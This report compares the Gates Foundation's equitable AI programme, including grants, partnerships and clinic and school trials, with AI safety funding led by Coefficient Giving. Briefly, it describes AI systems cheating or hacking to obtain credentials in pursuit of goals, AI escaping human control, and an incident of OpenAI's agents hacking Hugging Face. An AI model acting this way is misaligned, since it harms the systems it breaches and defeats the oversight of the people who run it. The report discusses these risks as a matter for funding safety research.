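# The Gates Foundation's equitable AI programme compared with funding for AI safety

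## What the Gates Foundation means by equitable AI and what it pays for

The Gates Foundation is a philanthropic organisation in Seattle that funds work against disease and poverty, mostly in poor countries. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, started it in 2000 with Melinda French Gates, then his wife, and now chairs it. Chief executive Mark Suzman runs it "under the direction of Bill Gates and our governing board", according to its *As Global Health Faces Reversal in Progress*. The budget for 2026 is $9 billion, and Suzman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he does not expect it ever to fall below that. The foundation plans to spend $200 billion through 2045 and then close.

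At least 70% of its funding over those twenty years will go towards ending preventable deaths of mothers and children and controlling key infectious diseases, Newsday reported in February 2026. A third goal, reducing poverty, covers education in the United States and farming in poorer countries. Suzman said at the time that the foundation was taking on no new priorities, so AI is a means to these three goals. Gates promised in August 2026 that "all of our work" would "take full advantage of AI", according to the Associated Press report *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026).

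Other funders give money to prevent AI catastrophes. One of them is Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

These funders are concerned with two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with AI's help, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against human intentions and that nobody can stop or correct. In Shao's (2026) interview, *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*, the Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt raised a worry between the two, that a capable system may pursue its assigned goal by cheating, hacking or obtaining credentials in ways its developers never anticipated. This falls short of loss of control as long as someone can still switch the system off. Safeguards are the tests, monitoring, technical limits and rules that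 guard against all of these dangers. Pollard writes that the foundation "is focused less on funding safeguards" than on spreading AI's benefits.

### The reasoning

The foundation uses "equitable AI" to mean AI whose benefits reach the people whom markets and governments usually serve last. Suzman gave the current version of the argument in *Principles guiding our work with AI* (October 2026). Suzman argues that a handful of wealthy countries hold the data that AI learns from, the infrastructure that runs it and the markets that fund it, so the people who shape the technology and gain from it are largely those who have always benefited first. Suzman adds that progress towards equal opportunity "is never automatic" and requires deliberate choices about whom an innovation is for.

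*The first principles guiding our work with AI* (Suzman, 2023) explains more clearly how concentration leads to a worse product. A language model relies on statistical patterns in its training data. Marginalised communities had little say in that data, so the patterns fit them less well, and the model is more likely to make errors or show bias when serving them. The foundation's 2026 Goalkeepers report, part of an annual series on progress towards the United Nations development goals for 2030, gives an example. A pregnant woman in Malawi says that her water has broken, and a model trained on limited language data translates this into English as having "thrown away water". *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* (Pollard, 2026) highlights the same case. The report's general thesis, as summarised in *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (Gates Foundation, 2026), is that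 AI could close longstanding gaps in health and well-being or widen them.

Gates (2026) writes in *Expanding access to health care through AI* that people in poorer countries have often waited decades for new technologies, and the foundation has spent 25 years trying to shorten that wait for medicines and vaccines. In Rwanda in July, he warned that bringing AI to Africa only after it had benefited wealthier nations would deepen health inequality, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). He said in an interview in Zawya's *Gates Foundation and OpenAI's $50mln push for AI health in Africa* that the AI revolution should happen in poor countries at least "as quickly as it happens in the rich countries".

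The foundation's argument relies heavily on a comparison with vaccines, which fits only in part. Every dose of a vaccine needs a factory, a supply chain and a buyer, whereas a chatbot can reach a connected phone on the day of its release. The other things a useful tool needs take longer to arrive, including speech data in smaller languages, links to clinic records, a fit with national treatment guidelines, and evidence that nurses do better with the tool than without it. Few customers will pay for any of these in a poor country. The foundation's case is much stronger for funding them than for funding access to AI in general, and most of its programmes do pay for them.

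### What the principles require

The October 2026 text draws on lessons that Suzman says the foundation has learned in 25 years. These are to listen to communities before settling on solutions, invest in data systems that show who is being missed, build local capacity, support governments in setting their own priorities, and create the conditions for companies to widen access. Much of this restates the six principles of 2023, which already called low-income countries "essential collaborators" in the design of AI tools. The treatment of business has changed somewhat. In 2023 the foundation gave the possibility that companies would commercialise AI tools as a reason to be transparent, while the 2026 text presents the private sector as one way to bring innovation to more people.

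The 2023 principles call for regular privacy and security assessments, compliance with data protection laws, informed consent before anyone collects sensitive data, a way to opt out, and materials in local languages. They also commit the foundation to start with "a confined set of use cases" and to scale up as evidence accumulates. Suzman described two oversight bodies, an internal task force that the foundation set up in March 2023 and an advisory committee of outside experts on ethics and equity that it was still establishing.

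Safety in this document means the safety of a product in use. The document lists bias, error, misinformation and the mishandling of personal data as dangers, and does not mention biological attacks or AI systems that escape human control. That scope is reasonable for an organisation that buys tools for clinics and schools, but a grantee could meet all six principles and do nothing about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to very many deaths or to a lasting loss of human control.

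The foundation also sounds less cautious and gradual now than it did in 2023. In September 2026, when some of the largest AI companies were urging their industry to slow the development of advanced models, Suzman told Pollard that the foundation's language work must go on "full speed ahead". He added that the foundation would want to build these language sets "even if AI was frozen right now", since existing models could already use them. He is right that making today's models usable in more languages does not depend on anyone building a stronger model.

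### The $1 billion commitment

The foundation announced its largest AI commitment, $1 billion over two years, on 15 September 2026, together with the Goalkeepers report. Pollard gives approximate amounts for each part. The yearly figures below assume even spending and a budget that stays at $9 billion.

| Purpose | Two-year total | Per year | Share of yearly budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
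| Health | $400 million | $200 million | 2.2% | A tool that checks clinicians' reports for overlooked symptoms |
| Education | $400 million | $200 million | 2.2% | A tool that helps teachers rework lessons around what a class has not understood |
| Agriculture | $100 million | $50 million | 0.6% | An app with advice on weather, pests and fertiliser |
| Language data | $100 million | $50 million | 0.6% | Data sets in the languages of underserved communities |
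| Total | $1 billion | $500 million | 5.6% | |

So roughly one dollar in eighteen goes to AI under this commitment. That share is a minimum, because Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, gives the figure as "at least" $1 billion and reports that Suzman expects it to grow. The money is also still a pledge, and grants often take longer to pay out than headlines suggest.

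Maternal and child health and infectious disease take at least 70% of the foundation's money overall, but health gets only about 40% of the AI commitment, and education gets as much. Some of the education work will also benefit American children. The Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity* lists underserved communities in the United States among the people the foundation wants to reach, and shows pupils in Newark, New Jersey, using an AI teaching tool called Khanmigo. The foundation's idea of equitable AI therefore extends beyond low- and middle-income countries, although most of the AI work takes place there.

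Suzman called the sums a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on their commercial products, and told Bishop that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

### How the main programmes work

The foundation makes grants and partners with AI companies. The partnerships have the larger headline figures, but those figures combine money with non-cash contributions. Adding them to the $1 billion could also count some money twice.

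The oldest of the foundation's current AI programmes gives small research grants under Grand Challenges, a scheme the foundation created in 2003 to fund early scientific ideas. In 2023 it asked for proposals to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on health and development problems. It planned to spend $3 million and received more than 1,300 proposals from nearly 50 countries, according to Devex's *Gates Foundation's global health tech chief on the future of AI use*. It eventually gave about $5 million in cash to nearly 50 projects. Each grant was capped at $100,000, enough for a prototype and a small test.

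Horizon1000 is the first of the two large company partnerships. In January 2026, the foundation and OpenAI committed to bringing AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and their surrounding communities by 2028. The partnership starts in Rwanda and will then expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, according to *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026). GeekWire reported that the tools will help health workers with patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, and will follow each country's clinical guidelines.

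OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) states that the two partners are together committing $50 million in "funding, technology, and technical support", though some later press coverage implies that OpenAI put in $50 million of its own. The total comes to $50,000 for each of the 1,000 clinics, but *Horizon 1000* does not specify how much of that is cash and how much is software and engineers' time.

The partnership with Anthropic is four times as large, and its funding is easier to break down. In May 2026 the two organisations committed $200 million over four years. Anthropic is providing half as staff support and usage credits for its Claude models, officials told Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters, while the foundation's half consists of grants, programme design and expertise. So at most $100 million is cash, or an average of $25 million a year. The credits are useful, but their face value may well exceed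 Anthropic's cost of supplying them, and a clinic cannot use them to pay a nurse or buy a generator.

Anthropic says health takes the largest share. Researchers will use Claude to screen possible vaccines and drugs before laboratory development begins, starting with polio, preeclampsia (a dangerous disorder of pregnancy) and HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer. HPV kills about 350,000 people a year, 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries, and drug companies have had little commercial reason to look for treatments. The partners will also make the foundation's malaria and tuberculosis forecasts usable by people who don't specialise in modelling. They are also building literacy and numeracy apps for sub-Saharan Africa and India, and data sets on local crops.

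Anthropic and the foundation intend to release much of this as public goods, namely data sets, and benchmarks that measure how well a model does a given job. Janet Zhou, a director at the foundation, told Dastin that partners and governments had asked for this, partly because they feared "proprietary lock-in". That fear is understandable, since half of the programme's value is credits for one company's product.

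The language coalition addresses a weakness all these tools share. Leading models serve only a small percentage of the world's 7,000 languages well, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the coalition's joint commitment. The coalition's 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, want to reach more than 3 billion people over five years. They aim to gather speech and text with the speakers' consent, open the non-proprietary data to every developer, set benchmarks, and get model-makers to use them. Google, for instance, has been paying for more than 150,000 hours of recorded speech from every district in India.

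The signatories have agreed to coordinate, and the pact's effect depends on what each of them does. A secretariat will track the commitments, and the foundation may encourage partners to fill gaps, but Pollard found in September that the governance was still unsettled. The companies have their own reasons to take part, since open data will improve commercial models as well as everyone else's. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic conceded that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

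Evidence for AI in Health has the smallest yearly budget of the recent joint programmes and most resembles the work that AI safety funders support. The foundation launched it in February 2026 with Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, two other large funders of health research. The Borgen Project reports that the three funders committed $60 million over three years to researchers in low- and middle-income countries, for studies of language models in clinics, tools that read diagnostic scans and models that predict disease risk. The foundation's announcement, *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026), presents proof of safety and effectiveness as a way to get good tools into wide use sooner.

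These studies test whether a tool helps or harms patients, not whether the model underneath could help someone build a weapon. The three funders' $20 million a year is a tenth of the $200 million a year that the foundation alone now plans for AI in health. The three-year programme began in February 2026 and runs into 2029, but Horizon1000 aims to be in 1,000 clinics by 2028, so some of the evidence will arrive after the tools it was supposed to guide are in use.

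### From a grant to a patient in Rwanda

Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 patients, against a recommended four, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026). Nurses run many of its health posts without a doctor at hand. David Kamugundu of the Kigali company eFiche won a Grand Challenges grant to add an AI assistant to the company's existing web-based electronic medical records system.

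Grand Challenges' *AI-Enhanced Clinical Decision Support for Nurse-Led Health Posts in Rwanda* describes how the company trains a language model on past health data to help predict diagnoses and builds it into the records system. When a nurse opens a patient's record during a visit, the model offers diagnostic support, suggests a treatment plan based on the latest medical guidelines and flags possible adverse events. The nurse decides what to do, so the software affects the patient only through the nurse's decision.

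In November 2025 the foundation moved from funding a prototype to funding wider use with a second grant, worth $2,213,251 over 36 months, according to the Gates Foundation's *eFiche Limited* (2025). That is about 22 times the maximum for one of the 2023 AI grants. The new grant is partly meant to produce evidence and models that other countries can copy. In the same month the foundation gave the non-profit Clinton Health Access Initiative $4,303,227 to help Rwanda's health ministry run a national health data centre and an AI laboratory (Gates Foundation, *Clinton Health Access Initiative Inc*, 2025). A further pledge of up to $7.5 million over three years supports the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which helps promising tools spread, according to allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026).

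For one small country, that is a serious attempt to build the parts around the model, and the money is cash. But software does not add nurses to the one per 1,000. It can only make each nurse quicker or more accurate, and trials are needed to show whether it does. Under the 2023 principles, equitable access includes ownership, maintenance and support. The eFiche grant runs out around the end of 2028, and after that someone in Rwanda, most likely the health ministry, will have to pay for the software, the connection and the model behind it.

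## What funders of AI safety pay for and how they choose

The AI assistant in Rwanda's health posts runs on a language model, and the Gates Foundation pays to make that model useful to nurses. Funders of AI safety pay for work on the models themselves, work on the rules that govern them, and training people for both kinds of work. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders.

### Where Coefficient Giving's money comes from

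Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities in global health, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By the time it changed its name from Open Philanthropy, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. The couple intend to give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes.

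The organisation changed its name because it wanted more donors. When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires had given away less than 5% of their wealth, and that many donors doubted they could find outstanding things to fund. It therefore turned its programmes into funds that other large donors can join. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of a total of more than $1 billion in 2025, so about four-fifths of the money still came from the couple behind Good Ventures.

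### The AI fund and four of its grants

The AI programme had changed its own name a month earlier, from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. "Transformative" means powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) was meant to correct some people's impression that the funder opposed AI. The vast majority of the money still goes towards preventing catastrophes, for three stated reasons: everyone benefits from a lower risk, so no company can charge for it; competition rewards companies that spend too little on safety; and governments have been slow to respond. Suzman's case for equitable AI starts from a different market failure.

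The fund supports technical safety research, AI governance and policy, and training for people who want to work in the field.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is a $160 million technical grant to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The money will pay for researchers and for AI models that help them with mathematical theory and experiments. Resolution hopes to find alignment methods that people can trust more, or else to learn why alignment is hard.

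On the governance side, Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four years. Epoch AI measures what AI systems can do, publishes data on where the technology is heading, and is now adding work on the economics of AI. This work is governance in a loose sense, since it supplies facts to the people who write rules. The fund also pays for policy work more directly. Longterm Wiki's *AI Governance RFP* describes a call for projects on policy, coordination and oversight.

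Training grants are much smaller. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with a Stanford group, who thought software engineers needed a summer programme to prepare for careers in AI safety. The project became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. A more recent grant, of about $1.04 million in January 2025, went to ARENA, a programme that teaches engineers the machine learning skills they need for alignment jobs, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*.

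### The selection rule

Coefficient Giving compares causes before it compares grants, using the same three criteria for both. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little money and attention the problem already gets. Tractability is how much progress more funding could bring. The funder uses all three as proxies for its ultimate goal, doing the most good per dollar.

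The rule works especially well for lead poisoning. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* estimates that lead poisoning kills more than 1.5 million people a year, yet until recently philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it. Progress was also clearly possible, since a study found that blood lead levels had fallen by about 30% after the authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric. Few causes are this easy to measure. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to give more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, because a problem that looks hopeless in year two may look manageable in year five.

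The funder combines this rule with what it calls hits-based giving. It tries to maximise expected value, meaning the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million, one that is certain to prevent 500 deaths and one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, the funder regards the two as equally promising.

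In its original essay on the subject, Open Philanthropy said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" and suspected that much of the best philanthropy would fail. The current version makes the milder claim that some grants will have no impact, many will do about as well as expected, and a few will account for a disproportionate share of the good. It also says the funder's estimates are probably too optimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants.

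The funder cites MATS as one of its successes. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That is an impressive return on a first grant of $250,000, although later funding helped. But the programme accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and some of those it accepts would surely have entered the field anyway. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

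The broader historical case has a similar weakness. Coefficient Giving cites the Green Revolution in farming, the contraceptive pill and the polio vaccine as successful bets, but a list of successes cannot show how many similar bets failed. To its credit, the funder names some of its own disappointments, including gene drive research on malaria that has yet to save lives and pandemic policy work that lost momentum. Success and failure will be harder to tell apart in AI safety, because success would mostly mean that disasters did not happen.

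### The Resolution grant under the rule

The $160 million for Resolution scores very high on importance. If advanced AI did escape human control, the harm could reach everyone alive.

It is harder to judge how neglected the work is. AI companies do alignment research too, with far more money and computing power than any non-profit has. Resolution argues that rigorous theory has mostly moved at the pace of universities and small non-profits, while the companies quickly build ever stronger systems. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. That may mean others have overlooked the work, but Resolution is also new and plans to approach more donors once it has results to show.

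Tractability is the weakest of the three. Resolution argues that the best AI models can now make real progress on theory, so a small team could achieve much more than before. It is unknown whether that progress will extend to systems more capable than people. By holding back $52 million, about a third of the grant, the funder limits its losses if hiring goes badly, but this doesn't protect it if the research goes badly.

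A rough calculation shows how much importance matters here. The example of the two grants implies a price of $2,000 per death prevented. At that price, a $160 million grant would have to prevent 80,000 deaths. The world has about 8 billion people, so the grant would be worth making if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by just one in 100,000. Nobody can measure whether a grant achieves this. It could have no effect, or do harm if the research helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

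Coefficient Giving says that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual AI grants is less informative when the goal is to make a global catastrophe less likely, so it ranks proposals against each other and relies more on judgement. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Resolution's grant took just six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Moving quickly makes sense if powerful AI is only a few years away, but it leaves less time to spot a bad grant.

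### The spending totals compared

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it said it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger had written in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. The totals cover technical safety, security and building the field. The announcement does not list governance and policy among these areas, so the full AI figure may be higher.

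| | Coefficient Giving, AI safety | Gates Foundation, equitable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly amount | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | About $500 million |
| Basis | Commitments made in the year | Half of a two-year pledge |
| Share of the funder's giving | About a third in 2025 | 5.6% of the 2026 budget |
| Main uses | Researchers, computing power, training | Tools for clinics, schools and farms; language data |

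Coefficient Giving is committing at least twice as much to AI safety this year as the Gates Foundation plans to spend annually on equitable AI, but the gap in actual yearly spending is probably smaller. Several of the large 2026 grants cover more than one year, including Epoch AI's and one of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control. If Coefficient Giving counts such grants in full when it approves them, as the word "committed" suggests, its payments in 2026 will fall well short of $1 billion. The Gates Foundation's $500 million is a yearly average of money it has promised, and its actual payments may vary just as much from year to year.

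The two sums also buy different things, so they are hard to compare dollar for dollar. Once researchers publish a better way to test a model, every developer can use it at little extra cost, whereas a clinic tool has to be adapted and paid for in each country. The figures do reflect the funders' priorities, since AI takes a far larger share of Coefficient Giving's money than of the Gates Foundation's.

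### Coefficient Giving also funds global health

The Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving both fund work that helps the poor. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, roughly equal to its expected AI safety commitments (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Its largest grant ever is for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It is providing $212 million of the $276 million total, and GiveWell is providing the rest.

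The increase is a one-off. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it expects much more money from other donors in the coming years, so it wants to spend its own sooner and give charities time to grow. It admits the new money may never arrive.

Coefficient Giving has also begun to fund work on what AI will mean for poor countries. Its *Request for Proposals* offers $10–30 million for projects such as redesigning tax systems in case AI shrinks income from work, or preparing clinical trials for a large increase in new drugs. The call is not meant for projects that use AI as a tool in health, education or agriculture, which will receive most of the Gates Foundation's $1 billion. Coefficient Giving says it will keep supporting such tools through its regular grants. The two funders differ much more in their AI programmes than in the rest of their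 work.

The Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving have also worked together on projects outside AI. The Gates Foundation and Good Ventures both put money into the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which Coefficient Giving launched in 2024 with $104 million and has since expanded to over $125 million. The Gates Foundation gave $10 million through the fund and planned to spend another $10 million on lead directly, according to the Center for Global Development. Coefficient Giving has also funded the Gates Foundation. *Announcing the Awardees for Our $150M Regranting Challenge* (Smith, Oehlsen and Berger, 2023) reports awards of $65 million to the foundation's global health innovation programme and $5 million to its global education programme, nearly half of the total prize money.

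### Other safety funders

The other funders are smaller, and most figures for them are estimates that partly overlap. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025 and is on pace for about $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion this year across all its causes, perhaps a quarter for AI safety. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, plans to donate $100 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million in 2025 and plans to give $20–40 million this year. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, put $10 million into safety research in 2025. EA Funds is starting a Transformative AI Fund for young projects and expects most of its grants to bring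 "no or modest returns".

### Ties to AI companies

In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Joe Carlsmith, one of Open Philanthropy's longest-serving thinkers on AI risk, left for Anthropic the same year.

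The donors also have financial ties to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures also invested. Coefficient Giving has AI and biosecurity investments and has promised future equity from them to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

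These ties create a conflict of interest, since people who profit when AI companies grow are also paying for research and policy work that might slow those companies down. Nothing here shows that the investments have changed a grant. Redwood Research's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Coefficient Giving then funded Redwood's expansion. But the investigation concerned OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of how the funder would treat critics of Anthropic.

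The ties also make safety funding depend on how well the AI industry does financially. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of funding to two stock market listings, and Anthropic has since completed its own. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both "pretty leveraged into AI", and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter suggested that this might be fine, because safety funding would then matter less. That is plausible if the crash came because AI progress had stalled. But if investors had overpaid, or if one company collapsed while its rivals carried on, the danger would remain and much of the money to address it would be gone.

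## The arguments for funding access and for funding safety

Each kind of funder has a case that breaks down into a few premises, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. The case for paying to spread AI has three:

1. AI tools improve care, teaching or farming in places that are short of staff.
2. Markets will not supply such tools to poor people soon.
3. The gains do not depend on faster development of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

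### Trials in clinics and schools

Researchers have repeatedly tested a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi. It checks the electronic record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. After a red signal, the clinician must read a warning before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed the notes and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their patients did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

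A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), made patients' health its main measure. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who are practitioners with a three-year diploma, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers instead estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have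 missed a smaller benefit.

The tool again improved the notes, but better notes may not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with funding from the Gates Foundation and the World Bank. Health workers wrote a care plan, then revised it after a language model commented on it. A physician then examined the same patient and later judged both versions without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The model made almost four recommendations per patient, and the health workers were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

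This was a prototype, and the health workers would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. Even so, the result makes the error reductions in Nairobi less convincing, because Penda's reviewers also worked from notes.

All three studies compared trained health workers who had AI with those who did not, but some places have no trained worker at all. Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, told Jerving about AI that reads tuberculosis scans in refugee camps in Chad, where "there were no radiologists". The case for access is strongest there, though a scan reader has a much narrower task than a chatbot that advises on every patient.

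The evidence from teaching looks better at first sight. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 1,328 pupils at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. One group could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school, where pairs of pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot while a teacher supervised. Six weeks later, that group scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the other pupils on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and about 0.24 higher on the English part. The median gain in education trials in low- and middle-income countries is 0.10 standard deviations.

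But the other group received no extra sessions, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of up to 18 hours of additional supervised study. Only 64% of the first group and 50% of the second took the final test. The effect stayed positive when the researchers corrected for the missing students, but it fell to 0.16 when they left out the largest school.

The Gates Foundation reports "meaningful boosts" in yields and incomes among farmers who follow AI advice. This is a funder's account of early results, which is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

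So the first premise is plausible for teaching and for jobs that nobody else can do, but unproven for chatbots that advise clinicians. Trials in poor countries are still rare. The Gates Foundation cites a count of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023, four of them in low- and middle-income countries.

### Markets and frontier models

The trials also offer some support for the view that markets will provide access to AI. The language model used at Penda cost four cents a visit, and the chatbot used in the Benin City schools was free to anyone who registered. Abaluck and colleagues note that health workers already consult chatbots informally.

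The model costs less than the work and infrastructure needed to use it, though. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017, and its staff made hundreds of design decisions, such as when a warning should interrupt a clinician. Many clinics have no electricity or internet connection. Slashdot's *Anthropic Forms $200 Million Partnership With the Gates Foundation* quotes Anthropic describing the partnership as a way to extend AI to areas "where markets alone will not".

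A rough calculation suggests that donors' money is most useful while a tool is being adapted and tested, and much less useful once the tool has been shown to work. If the Nairobi trial's central estimate is right, 1,000 visits cost $40 in model use and bring five fewer treatment failures, or $8 for each failure avoided. A health ministry could afford that even after adding software and training, and the trial also found savings of 15 cents a visit on antibiotics. But no ministry should buy the tool until someone has adapted it and shown that it works, and few companies will pay for a large trial in a poor country.

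The third premise holds up well for the language work. Suzman would continue that work even if AI were frozen, though he told Pollard that he neither expects nor wants a freeze. Korom and colleagues think the main bottleneck in clinics is putting models to use, and Penda chose its model partly because it answered quickly. In July 2026 the foundation granted $3,999,622 to adapt small open-source models to African classrooms (Gates Foundation, *Fab AI Foundation*, 2026).

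One objection is that these older models produced no clear gain in patients' health, so the hope must rest on better ones. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better. But in their trial, experts rated 92% of a sample of the tool's red warnings as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, while clinicians followed the advice in full only 20% of the time. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice were unjustified. A stronger model would not fix clinicians' failure to follow sound advice. The premise is weaker for the foundation's search for new vaccines and drugs, where better models could well speed up the science.

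### The charge that AI tools deepen inequality

Shaffer, Alenichev and Faure (2023), in the BMJ Global Health editorial *The Gates Foundation’s new AI initiative*, accused the foundation of favouring "magic bullet" technologies for problems with political and historical roots in its first round of language model grants. They argued that pushing these tools into fragile health systems "risks doing far more harm than good", and that new technology mostly helps the people who have access to it and control over it.

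Later evidence does not support the prediction of harm. Independent reviewers of the Nairobi trial linked none of its 33 serious adverse events to the tool. But the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so its clinics are unlike the fragile systems the critics had in mind.

There is more evidence for the worry about inequality. In Benin City, poorer pupils gained, but pupils from better-off homes gained more, so the gap between them grew. Pupils with better earlier marks also gained more, and the organisers could only choose schools that had computer labs.

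On control, the foundation can point to grants that build AI capacity in Africa. It gave $4,998,785 to a Kenyan organisation that develops models for speakers of African languages, according to the Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025). The African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi helps to run the $60 million programme of clinical evaluations. But Luchuo Engelbert Bain, who works at that centre, and Njei warn in *Equitable intelligence for Africa* (2025) that AI may push equity aside and that people in global health have never agreed on what equity means in practice.

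Local control does not answer the critics' deeper point, which is about what the money should buy. *Structural Barriers and the Future of AI in Global Health* makes the same point with the example of antibiotics, which did not bring equitable results where health systems were weak. The foundation's best reply is that about 94% of its budget goes to things other than the AI commitment. If AI began to displace vaccines or nurses in that budget, the critique would become much harder to answer.

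### The case for safety

The argument for paying to prevent AI catastrophes has four premises:

1. A catastrophe is likely enough to matter.
2. Grants can lower the odds.
3. The work is neglected, so another dollar still adds a lot.
4. Poor people would suffer too.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. This figure comes up constantly in debates about the first premise, but no such outcome has happened, so nobody can check how good these researchers are at predicting one. Experts also differ in what they fear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to name the three areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice,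 weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%.

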